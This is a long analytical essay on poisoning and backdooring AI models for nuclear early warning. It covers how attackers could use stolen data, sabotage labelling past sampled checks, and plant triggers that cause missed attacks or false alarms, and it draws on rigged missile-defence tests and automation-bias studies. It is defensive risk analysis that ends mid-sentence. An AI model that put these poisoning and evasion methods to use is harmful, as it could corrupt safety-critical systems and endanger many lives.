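In at least one major case, intruders altered a supplier's product and went undetected for months. In 2020, hackers whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence inserted malicious code into a program from SolarWinds, a Texas software company, and about 18,000 customers received the altered version. The security company FireEye discovered the alteration while investigating a theft from its own network. An intruder who altered training data and stole nothing would leave fewer clues.

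Theft also tends to leave more evidence than tampering because the stolen data have to leave the network. Copying 614 gigabytes creates a lot of outbound traffic, although careful intruders can spread it over weeks. Changing the labels on 100 recordings might alter a few kilobytes and send almost nothing out.

Spies also have more reason to steal than to tamper. They can use stolen plans immediately, but poisoned data are useful only if engineers train a model on them, the model enters service and it behaves as the attacker predicted. Theft is therefore probably much more common than tampering, and it is probably also easier to detect.

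### How stolen data could help an attacker

An attacker with a copy of the training data could add poisoned examples, train a similar model and see what happened. Without that copy, the attacker would have to guess how many examples to poison and how unusual they could look. In the radio experiment by Huang, Liu and Wang, the attacker needed a copy of the network the victim started from.

Stolen source code could show how engineers clean the data and which records they reject. Contract documents could show which companies supply recordings, who labels them and when the next delivery is due. An attacker might therefore steal this information from a well-connected contractor and tamper with the training data at a smaller company with weaker security.

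A state could steal missile data for many reasons other than poisoning a model, such as copying the technology or designing a missile that is harder to detect. A theft is therefore poor evidence that poisoning will follow. But after a theft, engineers should assume that the attacker could plan a more precise change to the training data than before.

### The people who label the data

Labelling could involve many people who have no other role in building the model. Labellers typically mark an object in a picture and choose its type from a list. The largest known US military labelling programme is the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's $700 million programme for satellite images.

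A warning model would need less labelling by people, because simulated data comes already labelled and public records identify most space launches. People would still have to label recordings of fires, sunlit clouds and wartime missile salvos. Those working on secret recordings would presumably need security clearances, which would keep out casual saboteurs but not necessarily a foreign agent.

Checking a sample of each labeller's work gives limited protection. Suppose each person labels 2,000 recordings and a supervisor rechecks 200 of them at random. If honest labellers mislabel 2 per cent, the supervisor will find about four errors per person. Someone who deliberately mislabels 40 more will have about eight errors in the sample.

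An honest person would have eight or more errors about 5 per cent of the time, so a team of 20 would typically include one such person. The supervisor might reasonably conclude that the saboteur was careless and offer more training. About 36 of the 40 deliberate errors would remain in the data unless someone rechecked all of the saboteur's work.

Having two people label every recording without seeing each other's answers would be safer, because a lone saboteur's false labels would mostly appear as disagreements. This would double the cost, and it would not help if both used the same stolen guidance or if an intruder changed the labels afterwards.

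### Insiders

An employee may already have permission to edit the data, and the edits may look like ordinary work. Someone whose job is to clean recordings can delete one or adjust its brightness without arousing suspicion. An outside hacker making the same edits from a stolen account might log in at an odd hour or from an unexpected place.

In 2025 Chenguang Gong, an engineer, pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets from the California company where he worked. He had copied more than 3,600 files to personal storage devices in 2023. The files included designs for space-based infrared sensors that detect nuclear missile launches. The case did not involve changes to the company's designs or data.

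Insiders have also sabotaged their employers' software. In 2025, a US court sentenced a developer to four years in prison for planting code that locked thousands of his colleagues out of their company's network. The code had a trigger, as a backdoor does, and activated when the company disabled his account. But it caused obvious damage at once, whereas someone who poisoned a warning model would want the tampering to go unnoticed.

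These cases show that employees can steal warning technology and hide code that runs only when a condition is met, but not how often an employee with access to sensor data would have both the skill and the motive to poison it.

### The US contractor security rules

The main US programme for checking contractors' security is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). It covers unclassified information that the government still wants to protect. A standard contract clause already required companies holding sensitive technical information to meet NIST's security requirements, and CMMC was supposed to check that they did.

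*CMMC in Effect* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes the programme's three levels. Level 1 has 15 basic controls, Level 2 has 110 requirements, and Level 3 adds 24 more. On 10 November 2025, the Pentagon began requiring companies seeking some contracts to assess themselves at the first two levels. Outside assessors were due to start checking many Level 2 companies a year later, and Level 3 was to follow in November 2027.

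The outside checks would have covered a large part of the industry. Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025) gives the Pentagon's estimate that 37 per cent of its contractors would need Level 2. Only 2 per cent could assess themselves, and the other 35 per cent would need an outside assessor.

On 13 July 2026, the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, suspended this next phase. In its announcement, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (Department of War, 2026), it blamed high costs for driving innovative companies out of defence work. Companies must still assess themselves and protect the data, and the government will check some of them. According to Byte Back (2026), a companion memo told officials to remove outside Level 2 assessments and Level 3 requirements from contracts.

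MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reports that a binding instruction followed on 3 September. The government estimated that each certification requiring an outside assessor would cost a small business $593,800, compared with about $388,600 for a self-assessment.

By late October, the task force reviewing the programme had outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The pause was still in force on 18 November, when small contractors testified to a House subcommittee. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that they wanted clearer instructions about which information needs protection. One of them, Lyndon Lattie, said his five-person company had received a quote of nearly $200,000 to prepare for and pass a Level 2 assessment, but he opposed lowering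 the standard.

Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, defended the review by saying that "compliance doesn't equal security" and that an assessment describes a single moment. Katie Arrington, who used to hold the job, disagrees and argues in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026) that this is the wrong time to loosen the standard.

Davies is right that assessments every three years could miss an intruder who arrives a month after one. But self-assessments have the same weakness, and the company also has a reason to give itself a good score.

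Recent legal settlements suggest that this interest is a real problem. In November 2026, ILC Dover and an affiliate agreed to pay $13 million over alleged security failures between 2018 and 2024 on contracts for the Missile Defense Agency and other customers. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) says that the allegations included missing security plans and inaccurate assessments, but no specific intrusion. The settlement followed a whistleblower's lawsuit and is the largest of its kind so far, according to Steptoe's *The Cost Of Cyber Noncompliance* (2026).

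In an earlier case, Raytheon and Nightwing agreed to pay $8.4 million over alleged failures at Raytheon between 2015 and 2021, according to the Justice Department's *Raytheon Companies and Nightwing Group to Pay $8.4M*. The National Law Review describes another contractor that government assessors scored at −170 on a scale from −203 to 110. Settlements involve companies that someone suspected, so they don't show how accurate most self-assessments are.

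### Do the rules protect data from changes?

The rules mainly protect secrecy. The inspector general says the standard contract clause requires companies to protect the "confidentiality" of technical information. In a passage quoted by MeriTalk, the second audit mentioned integrity, meaning protection from unauthorised changes, but described the danger as the disclosure of critical details.

The seven requirements in the "System and Information Integrity" section of NIST's list cover tasks such as fixing software flaws, blocking malicious programs and monitoring for attacks, but none makes a company verify that its data files are unchanged. Level 3 adds a check that critical software is genuine, but the check doesn't cover training data.

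Many of the controls would still make poisoning harder. Stronger logins keep out intruders whatever they intend, and limiting each account to its user's duties means fewer people can edit each file. Other controls, such as disk encryption, help much less. Encryption makes a stolen copy of the disk unreadable, but someone who has logged in with a valid account can usually still edit the files.

CMMC might not cover some useful training data. Public satellite images of wildfires contain no secrets, so a company might have no duty to protect its copies. But someone who altered those copies could change what a model learned to treat as harmless.

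Most recordings from warning satellites would probably be classified and come under separate rules, which have also put secrecy first. In 2020, the US agency that oversees contractors' classified computers set the default protection at "moderate" for confidentiality and "low" for integrity, although a customer could demand more.

### What would count as evidence of tampering?

The best evidence would be a difference between the training data and a trustworthy older copy. Engineers might find that a recording in the training set no longer matched the satellite's original archive, or that a label had changed without approval. They could then use activity records to find out which account made the change and when. If the account's owner was on holiday that day, sabotage would be much more likely than a mistake.

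Other evidence would be weaker. A cluster of similar errors in one person's work could come from carelessness, and an intruder's presence on a server proves only that tampering was possible. An intruder's program for editing sensor recordings would be strong evidence of intent, but investigators would still have to determine which recordings it had changed.

Victims might have no unaltered copy of their data, partly because old backups don't last. In the case CISA described, the break-in happened in January 2021 and CISA began responding in November. If the company had kept backups for 90 days, the oldest would have dated from August, more than six months after the break-in, so every backup could have contained the same altered files.

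The standard contract clause requires a company to report an intrusion within 72 hours of discovering it and to preserve copies of the affected systems for at least 90 days. Those copies would show the files as they were when the company found the intruders, not before the intrusion. The company might also have delivered altered data months earlier to a customer who then merged them with data from other suppliers.

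Investigators also usually have more urgent work, such as removing the intruders, finding out what they stole and getting the company running again. Checking a million sensor recordings for small changes would take specialists who understand the data, and investigators might see no reason to do it.

The lack of a known case is therefore only modest evidence that nobody has tampered with such data. If, for illustration, intruders had altered technical data at ten companies and each case had a 10 per cent chance of becoming public, the probability that none would be known is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. Researchers did not publicly explain the purpose of fast16, software from 2005 for sabotaging simulators, until 2026, and they had a copy of the program to study. An intruder who edited a few labels by hand might leave no program behind.

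## What do rigged and unrepresentative missile-defence tests show?

Data can also be misleading when no intruder has tampered with it. The people who run a missile test choose the target, the sensors and the recordings to analyse, and they often need the test to succeed. Critics accused US officials and contractors of misrepresenting two missile-defence tests, one in 1984 and one in 1997. Congress's auditors investigated both, so the public record shows in unusual detail how people produced the data and what they left out.

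### The Homing Overlay Experiment

Early US missile-defence interceptors carried nuclear warheads because they could not steer accurately enough to hit an incoming missile. The US Army's Homing Overlay Experiment tried to destroy a target by collision alone. *The Homing Overlay Experiment* (The Eagle, 2007), a history by the Army's missile-defence command, describes an interceptor with an infrared sensor, a computer that picked out the target from other objects in view, and a 13-foot net of spokes that opened just before impact. The interceptor missed in its first three tests. In the fourth, on 10 June 1984, it hit a dummy warhead more than 100 nautical miles above the Pacific.

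In August 1993, the New York Times reported, citing four unnamed former members of the Reagan administration, that officials had rigged the fourth test. *Reagan's great lie in the sky* (Usborne, 1993) reports that one of the four, a Pentagon scientist, said radio beacons had brought the two missiles together and claimed that another failure would have cost the programme hundreds of millions of dollars in congressional funding. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on ‘Star Wars,’ Paper Says*, the former officials also said that a wider deception programme fed false information to the Soviet Union, and that some of it reached Congress.

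Caspar Weinberger, defense secretary at the time of the test, called the idea of a deception programme "quite absurd". The test director acknowledged the beacons but said they only helped people on the ground track the missiles for safety. The Christian Science Monitor's *Hasty Judgment on Star Wars Test* reports a good technical objection from a retired general. The interceptor steered by infrared, so following a radio signal would have required a different guidance system that worked on its first flight. Many of the contractor's engineers would also have had to take part in the fraud.

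GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) found that the Pentagon had a plan to make near misses look like hits, so that Soviet leaders would overestimate US missile defences. It never told Congress about the plan. Stars and Stripes' *Star wars tests allegedly rigged to deceive soviets* (1994) reports that the target carried explosives that would destroy it even if the interceptor missed. The plan covered the first two tests, but the interceptor missed by too much for the deception to work, and officials dropped the plan before the third.

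GAO concluded that the interceptor in the fourth test did destroy the target by colliding with it, and that its own infrared sensor had guided it there. However, officials had made the target easier to see in infrared. GAO thought this was reasonable because the officials were unsure how well the sensor would work, but the Pentagon had not told Congress this either. Senator David Pryor, who had requested the investigation, still believed that the changes to the fourth test were part of a pattern of deception.

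GAO's findings are good evidence against the beacon story, but they also show that a genuine hit can make a sensor look better than it is. Anyone who knew only that the interceptor had found and hit its target would have overestimated how easily it could find an ordinary warhead.

The abandoned plan also shows how a genuine recording could be mislabelled in a warning model's training data. If the plan had worked, cameras and radars would have recorded a real explosion, and an honest analyst might have labelled the recording "hit". No check of the file would have revealed the error, because the deception would have been in the test itself. The plan is also a documented case of a state intending to use its own missile test to mislead a watching rival. But it was meant to deceive people about American technology, which is much easier than teaching a rival's model a particular mistake.

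### Telling a warhead from a decoy

The 1997 test, Integrated Flight Test 1A (IFT-1A), concerned the harder task of telling warheads from balloons. A light balloon can travel alongside a heavy warhead in space because there is no air to slow it down. From far away, each may appear to an infrared sensor as little more than a point of light, so software has to rely on small differences in their signals, such as how bright they are and how that brightness changes.

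Boeing built the sensor for this test, and its subcontractor TRW wrote the software. A rocket carried the sensor past a mock warhead and decoys but was not meant to hit any of them. Back on the ground, TRW's software measured several features of each object's signal and compared them with those expected for each type of object. It then ranked the objects by how likely each was to be the warhead. TRW reported that the software ranked the mock warhead first.

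The expected features are called reference data. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a US advocacy group, discusses them in a paper on decoys in interception tests because they give the defence a description of the targets in advance. TRW ran 1,000 simulations to predict what the objects in IFT-1A would look like. The software relies on reference data to identify a warhead, so they have much the same role as synthetic training data.

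### What the analysis left out

GAO found in 2002 that TRW based its claim of success on about a third of the signals from the flight. Most of the signals it left out came from early in the flight, when the sensor's temperature was fluctuating and the sensor kept losing the objects. These gaps would have made TRW's software drop every object and start again. TRW also said that the software it had available for a report due 60 days after the test could not process the full set. TRW had to cut the reference data to match, because the software compares real and expected signals from the same moments.

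Those reasons are plausible, but the contractors had more trouble explaining why they left out the last few seconds of data. An official review team said that TRW had stopped when objects began to leave the sensor's view, but GAO found that the omitted data began several seconds before that. Boeing said that the signals were blurred because the sensor was flying past the objects, and that this would not happen on a collision course. GAO could not confirm that TRW had used all the unblurred signals.

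In April 1998, the contractors published an analysis that included a few of these seconds, during which the software began to rank one decoy higher. The mock warhead stayed in first place, but GAO could not determine whether it would have stayed there if TRW had analysed the rest.

A Boeing engineer also tracked the real objects by hand, so the software that chose the warhead started with much cleaner data than it would have had in flight. The sensor's cooling system had not worked properly and its power supply was noisy, so it reported nonexistent objects at more than 200 times the rate Boeing allowed. Fully automatic software might not have been able to track the real objects among them.

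After noticing the decoy's rise, TRW changed the model that generated the reference data, and the software then gave more weight to the mock warhead and selected it. The change may have corrected a real error, but the engineers already knew which object was the mock warhead, so success on the same recording is weak evidence that the software would recognise a warhead in the next test.

### Schwartz, Postol and the reviewers

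In February 1996, before the test, Nira Schwartz, a senior engineer at TRW, told the company that a planned addition to its software could not extract the features it needed from objects an enemy might deploy. She demanded that TRW inform the Pentagon. TRW fired her the next month. She sued under a law that lets private citizens bring fraud claims on the government's behalf, and later amended her suit, alleging that TRW's reports on IFT-1A misrepresented how well the software had worked.

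Nichols Research, a company that helped the Pentagon oversee the project, tested the software in 48 simulated attacks, and it met Boeing's requirements in 45. However, Nichols had given the software perfect information about what each object would look like, and the decoys were simpler than those in IFT-1A. Nichols had planned to test the software on the real flight data but did not, citing limited resources. Its engineers told GAO that that test would have taken two weeks once they had all the necessary information.

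An investigator doubted that Nichols could be objective, so the Pentagon asked for a second review from the Phase One Engineering Team, five scientists from three government-funded research centres. They got essentially the same results as TRW. But they used one-third of the signals, which TRW had selected and Boeing and TRW had already processed, and they built their reference data from 200 of TRW's simulations. A team member defended this by saying that Schwartz had not accused the contractors of altering the raw data. GAO concluded that neither review had proved or disproved TRW's claim.

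The Justice Department relied mainly on these two reviews when it declined to join Schwartz's lawsuit in 1999, so its decision depended partly on the same selection of data as TRW's report and the second review. Repeating the analysis could reveal a mistake in TRW's calculations, but not whether TRW had selected the right data.

The second review also found that the software was unlikely to work well unless the reference data closely matched what the sensor detected, and that its performance could fall significantly if someone loaded incorrect reference data. This finding is the most relevant to data poisoning, because incorrect data would do the same damage whether an engineer or a saboteur supplied it.

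Theodore Postol, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a more serious accusation when he wrote to the White House in May 2000. He alleged that the contractors and the programme office had tampered with the flight data and altered their analysis to hide that very simple decoys could defeat the system. He argued that the warhead and the decoys did not differ in any way the sensor could have used to tell them apart.

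GAO found that nobody had independently verified the contractors' claim that the objects were distinguishable. It consulted Mike Munn, a former chief scientist for missile defence at Lockheed. He thought warheads and decoys probably do look different in infrared, but that engineers might not be able to predict the differences. If Munn was right, Postol's claim was too strong, but Postol still had good reason to doubt the software, which needed accurate predictions.

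GAO's findings mostly suggest that the contractors did not hide the problems. The contractors disclosed the key limitations in writing between August 1997 and April 1998. Officials from the project office and Nichols said the contractors had told them about all of these problems in person in late August 1997, although nobody could produce a record of those conversations. But the first report stated that the software had picked out the warhead and omitted how little of the data the software had used, which did not appear in writing for more than seven months. Project officials did not tell the rest of the Pentagon about the problems because they considered their own office responsible for the contract.

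A Pentagon spokesman told reporters that GAO's findings didn't matter because the hardware had been out of the programme for more than four years, according to Fox News' *GAO*. Boeing's sensor had lost to a competing design from Raytheon. The spokesman's argument is a fair answer to anyone who used IFT-1A to judge the later system, but it doesn't address how the Pentagon checked its contractors' data.

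### Easier targets in later tests

The programme planned 19 more flight tests from 1999 to 2005, in which the interceptor would try to hit a mock warhead. Its manager decided the early tests should include only one decoy, a large balloon. Postol saw this as a way to hide the sensor's weakness. Officials told GAO they were following the advice of an independent panel, which had said that hitting a warhead was difficult enough without adding decoys to the first attempts.

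The panel's advice is sensible engineering, because a failure is easier to explain when a test involves one difficulty at a time. But a hit in such a test is very weak evidence of how the system would perform against an attack with ten decoys. Even a long record of hits and misses would not solve this problem if most of the tests left out the same difficulty.

The Phase One scientists noticed that the planned first interception test had another advantage, because Boeing's sensor had already observed the proposed targets in IFT-1A. They expected those recordings to be extremely useful for preparing the reference data. They predicted success if the objects deployed as expected, but were less confident if the objects deployed differently, as had happened in earlier flights. Machine-learning engineers try to avoid this kind of overlap between training and test data.

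Good reference data also depend on knowing when the objects will appear and from what angle the sensor will see them. A scheduled test from a known launch site provides much of that information, which an enemy would try to conceal.

Some targets also carried beacons. An opinion column in the Bangor Daily News calls an interception test on 14 July, apparently in 2001, "rigged" because the target sent radio signals that helped the interceptor find it. The column says that the Pentagon eventually admitted this and explained that the beacon replaced a radar that was not ready. The column is a weak source and seems to have confused the two launch sites. Even if its account is accurate, using a beacon to replace a distant radar is less of a cheat than using one to guide the interceptor all the way to the target.

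The last part of the flight was still difficult in an earlier test. DVIDS's *Infrared Systems Cause Missile Test to Fail* reports that the interceptor missed because its infrared sensors failed in the final seconds, though the other guidance systems worked well.

After the July 2001 hit, some supporters said the system was ready to deploy. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Assessment* replied that the tests showed little about realistic conditions, although it accepted that such limited tests might be appropriate so early in development. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, had already made 50 recommendations in August 2000, including more launch sites and more areas for interceptions. GAO reported in 2004 that the Missile Defense Agency was acting on most of the flight-test recommendations, but would not finish many of them before it began fielding the system that September. Some concerns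 about realism remain, including the limited coverage of large attacks that DOT&E criticised in its 2026 review.

### Why people prefer flattering data

Data can be misleading for reasons other than deliberate deception. In 1984, a fourth miss in a row could have threatened the programme's funding, so the engineers had reason to make the target easier to see, whether or not they meant to deceive anyone. In 1997, Boeing and its competitor both wanted their designs selected. TRW also had a deadline, which it said determined how much of the data it could analyse.

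The people who might have corrected these tendencies had limited independence or time. The project office relied on Boeing to oversee TRW and had to avoid giving either competitor an unfair advantage. Nichols worked for the same office. The Phase One team had two months for its review but took about eight. Officials at two scientific societies told GAO that the team's members were "insiders" unlikely to be overly critical. The official who chose them replied that he wanted people who already understood the subject. Builders of an early-warning model would face a similar choice between independence and expertise when choosing reviewers.

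Boeing and TRW made the problem worse by the way they described the results. They called IFT-1A a "success" and the sensor's performance "excellent", and GAO objected that nobody had defined either word. The summary of the companies' main report described the cooling system as somewhat below expectations but good enough for the sensor to work. A manager who read only that summary could easily have approved the recordings for another use without learning about the noisy power supply or the missing signals.

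### From test data to training data

If engineers trained a model on recordings from tests like these, the choices that made the tests easier would leave errors or gaps in its training data.

| Choice in the test | What the training set would contain | Likely effect on a model |
|---|---|---|
| Blow up the target after a near miss | A miss with the label "hit" | It overestimates how often interceptors succeed |
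| Make the target easier to see | A correct label on an unusually visible warhead | It may miss ordinary warheads |
| Leave out periods when the sensor works badly | Mostly clear signals | It copes badly with a faulty or overheated sensor |
| Use one balloon as the only decoy | No examples of other decoys | It may mistake them for warheads |
| Track the objects by hand | Few false detections | It performs worse when software does the tracking |

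Only the first row involves a wrong label. In the other rows, every label could be correct, and an auditor who compared the labels with the recordings would then find no errors.

Leaving out difficult data can also make a model look much better than it is. Suppose a classifier identifies the warhead correctly 95 per cent of the time when the sensor is stable, but only 65 per cent of the time when it is not. If the sensor is stable for a third of the flight, the classifier's accuracy over the whole flight is:

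(95 + 65 + 65) / 3 = 75%

Engineers who tested it only on the stable third would report 95 per cent. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published comparable ones for IFT-1A.

An enhanced target could do more damage through a simulator than through its own recording. The Missile Defense Agency uses flight tests to check its simulations. Suppose a simulator shows a warhead at its true brightness, but engineers compare it with a recording of an artificially brightened target. If they don't know about the enhancement, they will conclude that the simulator is wrong and adjust it to match the recording, which will make every simulated warhead too bright.

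### Where the comparison fails

Nobody has reported that engineers used data from either test to train a warning model. GAO describes TRW's software as comparing measured features with predicted ones, and does not say that the software learned its rule from examples. The tests show how people can produce unrepresentative data about missiles, but not how much such data would harm a model trained on it.

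The interceptors' sensors also had a different job from those on warning satellites. An interceptor observes small, cold objects for tens of seconds, whereas a warning satellite looks for the hot exhaust of a rocket. A model that detected launches could learn from thousands of flights by many countries, most of which had no reason to help an American contractor's sensor perform well, so a few enhanced targets would make little difference. The comparison is more relevant to a radar model that separates warheads from decoys, since many of its best-documented examples would come from a country's own flight tests.

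Neither case is strictly data poisoning, because nobody was trying to change what a model learned. This difference affects how easily engineers could find the problem. If they had left out the periods when a sensor overheated, a test on complete recordings from another flight would probably expose the weakness, but the same test could miss a backdoor if the recordings didn't contain its trigger.

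An honest team could also solve much of the problem by documenting how it altered the target. The engineers in 1984 knew they had made their target easier to see. If they had measured the change and stored the measurement with the recording, anyone who used the data later could have allowed for the difference.

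## What would a corrupted model change in a warning decision?

A flaw in training data, whether accidental or deliberate, does harm only if it changes what officers and leaders believe about an attack. A corrupted early-warning model could cause a missed detection or a false alarm. Different safeguards apply to these two errors, and different people would benefit from each.

### A missed attack

If a model that filters infrared satellite data discarded the plumes of a real attack, NORAD would get no alert, and its officers would have no particular reason to look for an attack. Radar should still detect the warheads some minutes later. *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Hruby and Miller, 2021) estimates that leaders have about 15 minutes to decide during an attack by intercontinental missiles. If radar detected the attack ten minutes after the satellites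 would have, about five of those minutes would remain.

A missile attack would go unnoticed until the first explosions only if radar warning failed too. A second corrupted model might dismiss the radar tracks, or the missiles might come from a direction that the radars cover badly. Analysts would also have to miss any sign of the attack in other intelligence. Even if radar warning worked, officers might lose time working out why the satellites had reported nothing.

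A backdoor that made the model miss an attack could help a state planning a first strike, because its missiles might destroy silos, bombers and command posts before anyone ordered a response. Submarines at sea could still fire back, and the attacker would be risking its survival on a backdoor it could not have tested in a real attack. But even a backdoor that didn't work could be dangerous, because leaders who wrongly believed that a rival's warning system would fail might take risks they would otherwise avoid.

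How much a late warning matters depends on a country's forces and plans, and Lin argues that nobody can judge the risks of AI in nuclear command without considering them. A country that plans to retaliate only after an attack has landed loses relatively little from a late warning, while one with a launch-on-warning posture loses much more. A false alarm is also more dangerous under a launch-on-warning posture.

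### A false attack

Under the US two-sensor rule, a false attack alert from the model could lead to a launch only if radar showed the same attack or officers believed the alert despite contradictory radar data. The president would then also have to order a launch on warning alone.

Other countries' procedures may give people less chance to stop an error than the American one, in which a false alarm reaches the president only if officers pass it on. In Russia, according to Hruby and Miller, a launch alert goes to the leadership automatically. The duty officer reports it through a separate channel and can argue for blocking it as a suspected mistake, but has to do so in time.

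In September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, writes that Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, doubted the alarm because a real attack would probably involve more than five missiles and because the system was new. A saboteur could try to make a model report hundreds of missiles instead of five, and after years of reliable service, its newness would no longer be a reason for doubt.

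Checking an alarm also takes time, and a second sensor is little help if its data arrive after the decision. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said that during the fighting with India in May 2025, the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*).

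A state that planted a false alarm about its own missiles could bring retaliation on itself. A third country that wanted two rivals to fight would have a stronger motive to plant one, as long as nobody traced the sabotage back to it. Hruby and Miller suggest that a third party might fake the signals of an attack as a diversion. A rival could also cause false alarms that officers easily disproved, hoping the officers would come to ignore the system. But these alarms would probably prompt an investigation, which might find the backdoor.

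An attacker might benefit even without a working backdoor. In *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023) warn that poisoned data could give attackers a "liar's dividend", leaving leaders unable to decide or leading them to escalate by accident. The phrase usually means that once people know some evidence is fake, they start to doubt genuine evidence. A state might therefore gain just by convincing a rival that the rival's own model was corrupt. The warning is expert judgement based on interviews, panel discussions and a tabletop exercise, not a measured effect.

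| | Planted miss | Planted false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| What else would have to fail | Radar, other intelligence | Radar, the officers' scepticism, the leader's caution |
| Who could gain | A state planning a first strike | A third party that wants two rivals to fight |
| Main danger to its author | The backdoor fails and the victim fires back | The victim retaliates against the author |
| What would limit the harm | Submarines and other forces that survive | A policy of not launching on warning alone |

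Wehsener and colleagues report that the Russian and Chinese militaries worry about failing to detect an incoming attack. A state with that worry might set a low alert threshold, which would increase false alarms even if nobody had tampered with the model.

### When both models learn the same mistake

Dual phenomenology protects well only if the two sensors' errors are independent. If each sensor's model independently misses 1 per cent of attacks, both will miss the same attack 0.01 per cent of the time. Training both models on data from the same flawed simulator could make that figure much higher.

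Suppose each model misses a share *p* of attacks, and a share *c* of those misses comes from a flaw that both models learned, so that they fail together. The remaining misses are independent. Then, approximately:

both miss = *c* × *p* + ((1 − *c*) × *p*)²

With *p* at 1 per cent, this gives:

| Share of misses with a common cause | Attacks that both models miss |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.11% |
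| 50% | 0.50% |
| 100% | 1.00% |

If a tenth of the misses have a common cause, both models miss together about 11 times as often as they would if their misses were independent. If all of the misses do, the second model detects nothing that the first one missed. The same calculation applies to false alarms.

Some errors in a simulator would affect only one of the models. If the simulated exhaust is too bright, for example, it will mislead the infrared model but not the radar model. A false scenario is worse, because engineers may use the same simulated flight to produce both the satellite data and the radar echoes. If someone labelled an unusual pattern of launches as harmless in the scenario, both models could learn to dismiss it.

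These averages also don't show which attacks the models miss. If all the shared misses were of one kind of attack, an enemy who knew about the flaw could use that kind to get past both models every time. This is an important difference between sabotage and random error, although an enemy could also exploit an accidental flaw if it found one.

Adding more people doesn't help if they share a bias. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in pictures. When 10 per cent of the pictures showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1 per cent of those pictures on average. Under majority voting, the miss rate rose as the number of voters increased from one to seven, because voting helps only when each voter is right more than half the time.

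The students worked without AI, and cancerous cells were far more common in their pictures than nuclear attacks are in warning data. In a second experiment, Epping and colleagues gave people feedback on a practice stream in which half the pictures were positive. These participants missed fewer rare cases but raised more false alarms. Frequent simulated attacks might likewise lead warning crews to miss fewer real attacks but raise more false alarms.

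### Would operators notice?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether warning crews can catch a corrupted model. The closest military evidence is a survey experiment in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). The researchers asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. They then gave the cadets advice that might be wrong, described it as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and let them change their answers. The comparison group was 702 members of the public of similar age and education.

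In the paper's summary tables, cadets changed 14 per cent of their answers after advice, and the public changed 23 per cent. The text gives lower averages of 6.5 and 11.6 per cent, but cadets still changed fewer answers. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust in AI is better calibrated, meaning that it more closely matches how reliable the AI is.

That may be true, but the cadets were also better at the task. They got 77 per cent of the practice identifications right, compared with 52 per cent for the public, so they had less reason to change their answers. The public survey also took place three years earlier, in 2022. And changing an answer is sensible when the advice is right, so these overall rates can't show how often people accepted bad advice.

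An older medical experiment measured that directly. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
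|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In a study of mammogram reading, a system that suggested ratings first built radiologists' trust by performing well. When a later suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half the ratings right. A backdoored warning model would build trust in the same way, by performing well until its trigger appeared. However, the system in the study was simulated, and its error rate of 30 per cent on the 40 later mammograms was artificially high.

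Other research is more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, in nine studies but not in four others. All four had experts doing tasks that fitted their jobs, and among the nine, the bias was much weaker in the studies that also did this. Warning crews are experts with strong reasons to pay attention, so they might do better than online volunteers, although the radiologists were experts too.

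People can also trust a machine too little. In the tabletop exercise by Wehsener and colleagues, players had more confidence in human advisers than in AI. In 1988, according to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the US warship *Vincennes* rejected their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner as civilian and shot it down. Training could change these habits. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* concludes from experiments with a fictional medical task that people adopt less of an AI's bias when they are warned. But a crew that had heard many warnings about backdoors might also doubt a real alert.

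Human scepticism is much better protection against a false alarm than against a miss. Officers can question an alert, but if a model discards the data before they see it, they have nothing to question. The cadets and radiologists saw the picture as well as the advice, but a warning crew might see only the data the model had passed on.

Lin points out that a fully automated chain from sensors to a recommendation would technically keep a promise to have a human "in the loop", even if the leader at the end had no other information. It is also unclear whether "the loop" includes the assessment of warning data. Hruby and Miller report that in February 2020, the general who then led US Northern Command told Congress that people should supervise missile detection instead of approving each step, so that it could run at machine speed.

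### Should states use these models?

Saltini wants all nine nuclear-armed states to agree to a moratorium on neural networks in NC3 until engineers can explain the networks' outputs and solve their other technical problems. Poisoning is one of her reasons, along with false outputs and scarce data. The experiments on radar and text don't fully support her claim that one tampered data point can compromise a system, but her case doesn't depend on it. She cites as a precedent the 1992 US moratorium on nuclear tests, which gave scientists time to develop other methods.

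Lin doubts that states could verify any such agreement. Satellites can photograph missile silos but not software, and even an inspector in the building could not be sure what a computer was running. This is a serious objection to a treaty but a weaker one to a moratorium that a state adopts for its own protection. A state that kept neural networks out of its warning system would avoid the risk of poisoned training data whether or not its rivals did the same.

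Lin prefers to judge each use separately. He considers AI less risky when:

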